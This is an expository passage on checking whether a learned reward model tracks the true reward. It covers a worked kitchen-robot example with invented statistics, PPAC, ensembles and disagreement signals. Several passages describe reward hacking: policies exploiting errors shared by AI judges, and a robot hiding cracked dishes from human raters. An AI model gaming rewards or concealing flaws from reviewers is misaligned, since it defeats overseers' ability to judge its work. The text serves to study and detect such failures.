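If a robot will learn from scratch, its reward model needs to be tested on random trajectories as well as expert ones, because the robot starts by behaving randomly. *Rewarding DINO* reports that its reward model ranks moments in random trajectories much less reliably than moments in expert ones, although it trained on both. A high score on expert demonstrations therefore doesn't show that a reward model will work early in training, when the robot most needs guidance.

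People who use these benchmarks can reasonably reply that if all decent reward models train equally good policies, as most did in Malik and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between score and policy quality among those models has to be near zero, and it doesn't matter which one a developer picks. The benchmark is still useful for removing the bad models, and it takes a tiny fraction of the compute of 113 training runs. Malik and colleagues accept that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for a good policy. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and train it again from their own policy's parent, instead of downloading the finished model.

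Retraining the reward model addresses the reported failure because the reward model and the policy then come from the same parent model. It doesn't address the failure with coding agents, where the benchmark didn't flag a reward model that made training collapse. Retraining also produces a new reward model, whose score nobody has measured yet.

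## Estimating the correlation in practice

Suppose a team has trained a reward model for its kitchen robot and can also compute the true reward, as in a benchmark. The numbers in this example are invented.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The team stops updating the reward model and chooses 20 kitchens that supplied none of its training data. In each kitchen it records 50 trajectories of 40 transitions:

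- 10 from a robot that acts at random;
- 20 from policies saved at different stages of training;
- 10 from human demonstrations;
- 10 from a policy trained on the learned reward.

This mixture is the coverage distribution. It includes random behaviour because a new policy starts by acting randomly. It also includes the policy trained on the learned reward, because training pushes that policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. The robot always starts at its charger, and someone puts it back there on the last transition, so potential shaping adds the same amount to every return within a given kitchen.

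The team also decides in advance which statistic it will use to judge whether the reward is good enough. For example, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests models that predict a robot's movements, set rules based on Pearson's correlation before the results came in. It used Pearson's for its verdicts even though it reports the rankings with Spearman's.

The team then computes three kinds of correlation.

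| Level | Values compared | Mean over kitchens | Standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 2,000 pairs of canonical rewards in each kitchen | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Trajectories | 50 pairs of returns in each kitchen | 0.75 | 0.28 | −0.21 |
| Environments | 20 pairs of average returns, one per kitchen | 0.80 (a single figure) | – | – |

The 20 correlations behind the middle row are 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.81, 0.78, 0.75, 0.71, 0.64, 0.52, 0.26 and −0.21. The mean of 0.75 describes this list poorly, since half the kitchens have correlations of 0.85 or higher and two have very poor correlations.

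The worst kitchen has a skylight, and the learned reward is slightly too high at every step in sunlight. The robot's noisiest route happens to be the sunny one. The error hardly affects the correlation over single transitions, which is still 0.79 in this kitchen, but it adds up over 40 steps and reverses the ranking of whole trajectories.

The correlation of 0.80 across environments measures how well the learned reward identifies the kitchens where the robot does badly. That is useful to a company deciding where to send a technician, but it doesn't help to choose the best policy for a given kitchen. Pooling all 1,000 trajectories would mix this correlation with the one across trajectories.

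Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report their results separately in this way, for three simulators with two true rewards each. When a language model labelled the preferences from detailed descriptions, the Kendall correlations were 0.32 and 0.71 for the pandemic, 0.84 and 0.95 for insulin, and, as mentioned earlier, 0.20 and 0.97 for traffic. The mean of the six is 0.67, which isn't close to most of them. The standard errors in the paper come from repeating the method three times, so they show how much a figure would change in another run, but not what would happen in a fourth simulator.

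### How much information 1,000 trajectories contain

Trajectories from the same kitchen share its shelves, floor and light. Once ten of them have exposed the skylight error, the other 40 mostly repeat it. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent trajectories that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

Here n is the total number of trajectories, m is the number per kitchen, and c is the correlation between the errors of two trajectories from the same kitchen. With c = 0.3, the team's 1,000 trajectories are as informative as 1,000/15.7 = 64 independent ones. Recording 500 per kitchen instead of 50 would raise this only to 66, so adding kitchens would help more. The formula is exact for averages, such as the learned reward's average error, but only a rough guide for correlations. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and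 Shihab, 2026) applies the same formula to panels of AI judges, which also tend to make the same errors as one another.

For a correlation r computed from n independent pairs, Fisher's transformation gives a confidence interval. The quantity

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

is roughly normal with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The figure of 0.80 for environments rests on 20 pairs, so z = 1.10 with a standard error of 0.24. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.62 to 1.57, which corresponds to correlations from 0.55 to 0.92. Anyone who entered n = 1,000 by mistake would get 0.78 to 0.82.

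The mean of 0.75 needs another method, because it averages 20 correlations. The team can resample by environment:

1. Draw 20 kitchens at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all 50 trajectories of each kitchen drawn, and compute the mean correlation.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

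This gives an interval of about 0.62 to 0.85. Treating the 1,000 trajectories as independent would give about 0.72 to 0.78. Much of the difference comes from the skylight kitchen, which is missing from 36% of the resamples and appears at least twice in 26%.

The choice of sampling unit can change a conclusion. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tests whether disagreement among several models predicts their errors better than the size of the predicted movement, which requires no extra computation. With whole trajectories as the unit, disagreement had an advantage of 0.14 in Pearson's correlation, but the sample was too small to detect an advantage below 0.29. With shorter pieces of the same trajectories as the unit, the advantage appeared established.

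An interval for the mean correlation doesn't describe the worst case. One of the 20 kitchens had a negative correlation, which is compatible with anywhere from 0.1% to 25% of all such kitchens having one. The worst kitchen's result should also be checked against chance. With 50 trajectories, its correlation of −0.21 has a 95% interval of −0.46 to 0.07. Even after widening the interval because the team picked out the lowest of 20, the upper end is only 0.22, so the learned reward does track the true reward poorly in that kitchen.

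### Noise in the reference labels

If people score the trajectories, their mistakes lower the measured correlation, even for a perfect reward model. Let q be the share of the variance in their scores that comes from the true returns. If their errors are unrelated to the true and learned returns,

$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\sqrt{q}\,\rho$$

If the human scores have a reliability of q = 0.64, a learned reward whose real correlation with the true reward is 0.9 has a measured correlation of 0.72, and a perfect one has 0.8. To estimate q, the team can have two equally careful people score the same trajectories separately. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores is q. Dividing the measured correlation by √q corrects for the scoring errors but also widens the confidence interval, by a quarter in this example.

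When the labels are comparisons and a share f of them is wrong regardless of the pair, Kendall's τ is multiplied by 1 − 2f. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers are right by luck, so f = 0.05 and a perfect reward model would score 0.9. In practice, people make more mistakes when two trajectories are nearly equal, so noise lowers τ more in a sample of similar trajectories.

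The correction fails if the errors aren't independent. Two annotators who both overlook cracked dishes will agree, which makes the estimate of q too high. A reward model trained on labels from the same annotators may also have learned to overlook cracks, and then its measured correlation can be higher than the true one.

Afrin and Shihab study references that come from another reward model instead of people. They prove that independent noise in the reference can't be distinguished from an error that all the evaluated models share. Using two references whose errors are unrelated solves this, because the noise cancels from the covariance between the two sets of apparent errors. In their simulation, this method estimated the error variance to within 0.002 of the true 0.625. In practice, it is hard to find two such references. They tried two reward models from different families, whose rank correlation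 was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. An evaluator would reach quite different conclusions on open-ended prompts depending on which of the two served as the reference.

### A stand-in at a known distance

Outside benchmarks, a team usually can't compute the true reward and needs a substitute. When the true reward can be queried but is hard to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest making one limited set of queries, fitting a substitute to the answers, and comparing every later reward model only with that substitute.

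For correlations, there is a slightly sharper limit than the one from adding the two distances. If the stand-in has correlation a with the true reward and b with the learned reward, both positive, then the correlation between the learned and true rewards is at least

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If the learned reward and the true reward each have a correlation of 0.9 with the stand-in, their correlation with each other is at least 0.62. With correlations of 0.8 the minimum is only 0.28, and with 0.7 the correlation may not even be positive. The stand-in therefore has to track the true reward very closely for this bound to be useful.

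The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour outside the sample. Suppose the stand-in and the learned reward both have the oven error because they learned from the same flawed labels. If no transition in the sample involves the oven, both correlations and the guarantee can be 1 even though the robot trained on the learned reward fills the oven with dishes.

### Rankings by people

The team can instead ask people to rank trajectories, then compute the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between that ranking and the learned reward's ranking. This assumes that people can see and judge everything that matters. If the robot learns to shelve cracked dishes with the crack facing the wall, people watching the video will rank those trajectories highly. A reward model trained on similar videos will too, so the coefficient can be 1 even though both rankings miss the cracks.

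The coefficient can also be high simply because the trajectories differ so much in quality that even a badly flawed reward orders them correctly.

### Rankings from a sequence of improving policies

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues try to get a finer ranking without more human labels. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs of trajectories in which people preferred one to the other. They assume all the preferred trajectories come from one expert who is optimal under the true reward, and all the rejected ones from a single worse policy.

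The method first estimates $Q_E(s,a)$, the expected true return of taking action a in state s and then following the expert. It does this from the preferred trajectories alone. It then trains a policy to copy the rejected trajectories and improves that policy step by step:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\alpha\big[Q_E(s,a)-\mathbb E_{A\sim\pi_k}Q_E(s,A)\big]\Big)$$

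Each update makes an action more likely if the expert's estimated return after it is above the current policy's average, and α controls the step size. Wang and colleagues prove that with an exact $Q_E$ and exact updates, each policy is better than the one before until the sequence reaches the expert. They keep K policies, spaced about evenly in estimated value.

PPAC scores a reward model by running each of the K policies from the start state of each human-labelled pair. For each start state, it ranks the policies by average learned return and computes Spearman's correlation between this ranking and the known order. The score is the average of these correlations. Computing it requires running the policies in the environment, but not training a policy on the reward being tested.

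They tested it on DoorKey (K = 5), a small grid world in which an agent needs a key to open a door and reach a goal, and on HalfCheetah (K = 20). The flawed rewards include a bonus for a second goal, such as visiting another square or keeping the body at a certain height. The table also shows the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) and, for HalfCheetah, a version of PPAC that takes its sequence from successive stages of adversarial imitation learning.

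| Reward | DoorKey, TAC | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, TAC | HalfCheetah, imitation stages | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped true reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

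TAC gave a perfect score to a reward with a large bonus for the wrong goal, probably because the trajectories came from just two policies, a good one and a mediocre one, and even the flawed reward ranks the good one higher. PPAC detects the flaw because it ranks many more policies.

It is less clear whether 0.64 is the right score for the small bonus. Wang and colleagues designed the rewards to get steadily worse and judged PPAC by whether it reproduced that order. They don't report how policies trained on these rewards behave, and a small bonus may do little harm.

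The bottom row is also odd, because an uninformative reward should score around 0. In DoorKey the episode ends at the goal, so a positive constant reward gives a slower agent a higher total. A constant of −1 per step would instead favor a faster agent and should score close to 1. The paper's proof that adding a constant leaves PPAC unchanged is for tasks that never end. The random reward for HalfCheetah may have been higher for slow running by chance.

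PPAC ranks policies by how close they are to the expert, so it can't distinguish the expert's goals from its habits. If the expert always switched on the lamp before putting a dish away, a reward for switching on the lamp would rise along the whole sequence of policies and score close to 1. Mirage, the PointMaze reward with a false goal behind a wall, would probably score close to 1 as well, since policies between mediocre and expert are unlikely to go there. Wang and colleagues accept that a high score only shows that a reward is adequate for behaviour like that in the supplied trajectories. They also warn that with little data the estimate of $Q_E$ may be poor, in which case the policies aren't guaranteed to be in the right order.

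### Agreement among reward models

If several reward models trained with different methods or data agree, they may be right. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by the distance between them and regarding larger groups as more likely to be correct.

If the errors of different models are independent, agreement even reveals how good each one is. The correlation between models 1 and 2 is then the product of their correlations with the true reward, so three models are enough to work out all three:

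$$\rho_1=\sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}$$

For example, if the models correlate with each other at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, their correlations with the true reward are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

The formula is unreliable if the models share errors. Suppose each learned reward is the true reward, with variance 1, plus a shared error with variance 1 and an individual error with variance 0.1. The correlation between models is 2/2.1 = 0.95, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward. The actual correlation is $1/\sqrt{2.1}$ = 0.69.

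No formula that uses only the models' outputs can detect an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary function h to the true reward and subtracting h from every model's error, which leaves all the outputs unchanged. Distinguishing a true reward that includes h from a shared error therefore requires outside evidence or an extra assumption.

Reward models often share errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but that both kinds had errors that all members shared. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), models fine-tuned from the same base model may well make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. Afrin and Shihab estimate that in their tests,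 averaging four models reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would.

A policy can learn to exploit these shared errors during training. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the judges' combined score kept rising, because the policy had found patterns of reasoning that most judges approved of even when the solution was wrong.

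### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement among reward models is still useful for finding individual trajectories that need checking. Suppose five models give one trajectory standardized returns of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and give another −0.4, 0.1, 0.8, 1.9 and 2.6. Both average 1.0, but the standard deviations are 0.16 and 1.24, so the second trajectory is the one to show to a person.

The scores need centring first. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that preference training doesn't fix the level of a model's scores, so the standard deviation across models can be large even when they agree on every comparison. The level can also differ from prompt to prompt, so *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty about pairs of replies instead of single replies. For the kitchen robot, subtracting each model's average return in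 a kitchen is enough, because all trajectories there start and end at the charger.

Recent results on such warnings are mixed. Xu and colleagues used a single model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, and sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but slower language model. The table gives the resulting accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
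|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Choosing uncertain pairs beat choosing at random every time. On RM-Bench, though, random pairs gave about two thirds of the gain at 44%, so that much came from asking a better judge. An earlier study by Gleave and Irving (2022), which Afrin and Shihab cite, used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next. It found that this did no better than random choice and that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error.

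Disagreement between reward models is a stronger signal of quality when the behaviour is unusual. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds and measured how their disagreement correlated with a gold reward model's score. On ordinary replies from a language model, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless for judging quality. On replies from a policy trained to exploit one of the models, it was −0.70. This is a favourable case, because disagreement covers a much wider range on such replies and the policy was rewarded for producing replies that the other model scored badly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues conclude that disagreement is good for finding extreme failures but that subtracting it from the reward throughout training may just add noise. Consistent with this,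 a rule that penalized disagreement did not pick detectably better answers than a plain average in Afrin and Shihab's tests, although their language model solved only 3% of the problems, which left little room for a difference to show.

How uncertainty is measured also matters. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared ways to decide which prompts to send to a better judge. Treating a small gap between the scores of the two best replies as a sign of uncertainty captured only 5% of the possible gain. Asking the judge for a confidence interval captured 26%, and scoring the same reply several times did about as well. RewardUQ compared four methods, two of them based on ensembles, and found that none was consistently best. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method.

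A warning signal should also outperform a trivial baseline, such as the number of steps predicted. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied models that predict what a robot's surroundings will look like next. Disagreement identified the worst quarter of one-step predictions well in familiar situations (AUC 0.80), but the signal weakened as predictions reached further ahead. Pooling all the steps hid this decline because errors and disagreement both grow with time, and the step count alone ranked the pooled errors just as well. A team that flags trajectories by disagreement should therefore compare trajectories of similar length.

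Some methods rely on more than this evidence supports. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that a reward's error never exceeds some function of the uncertainty measured from disagreement among value estimates and among annotators. An error that all of them share violates that assumption. In the kitchen, if all five reward models overrate the oven by 10, a trajectory that ends with the dish in the oven gets a high score, but the shared error doesn't increase the models' disagreement.

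To look for such errors, the team has to use some of its human labels on unflagged trajectories, particularly those with the highest learned returns. It should also check a random sample of the rest. If people find no mistakes in 50 of these, up to 6% of the unflagged trajectories could still be wrong, and more if the 50 come from only a few kitchens.
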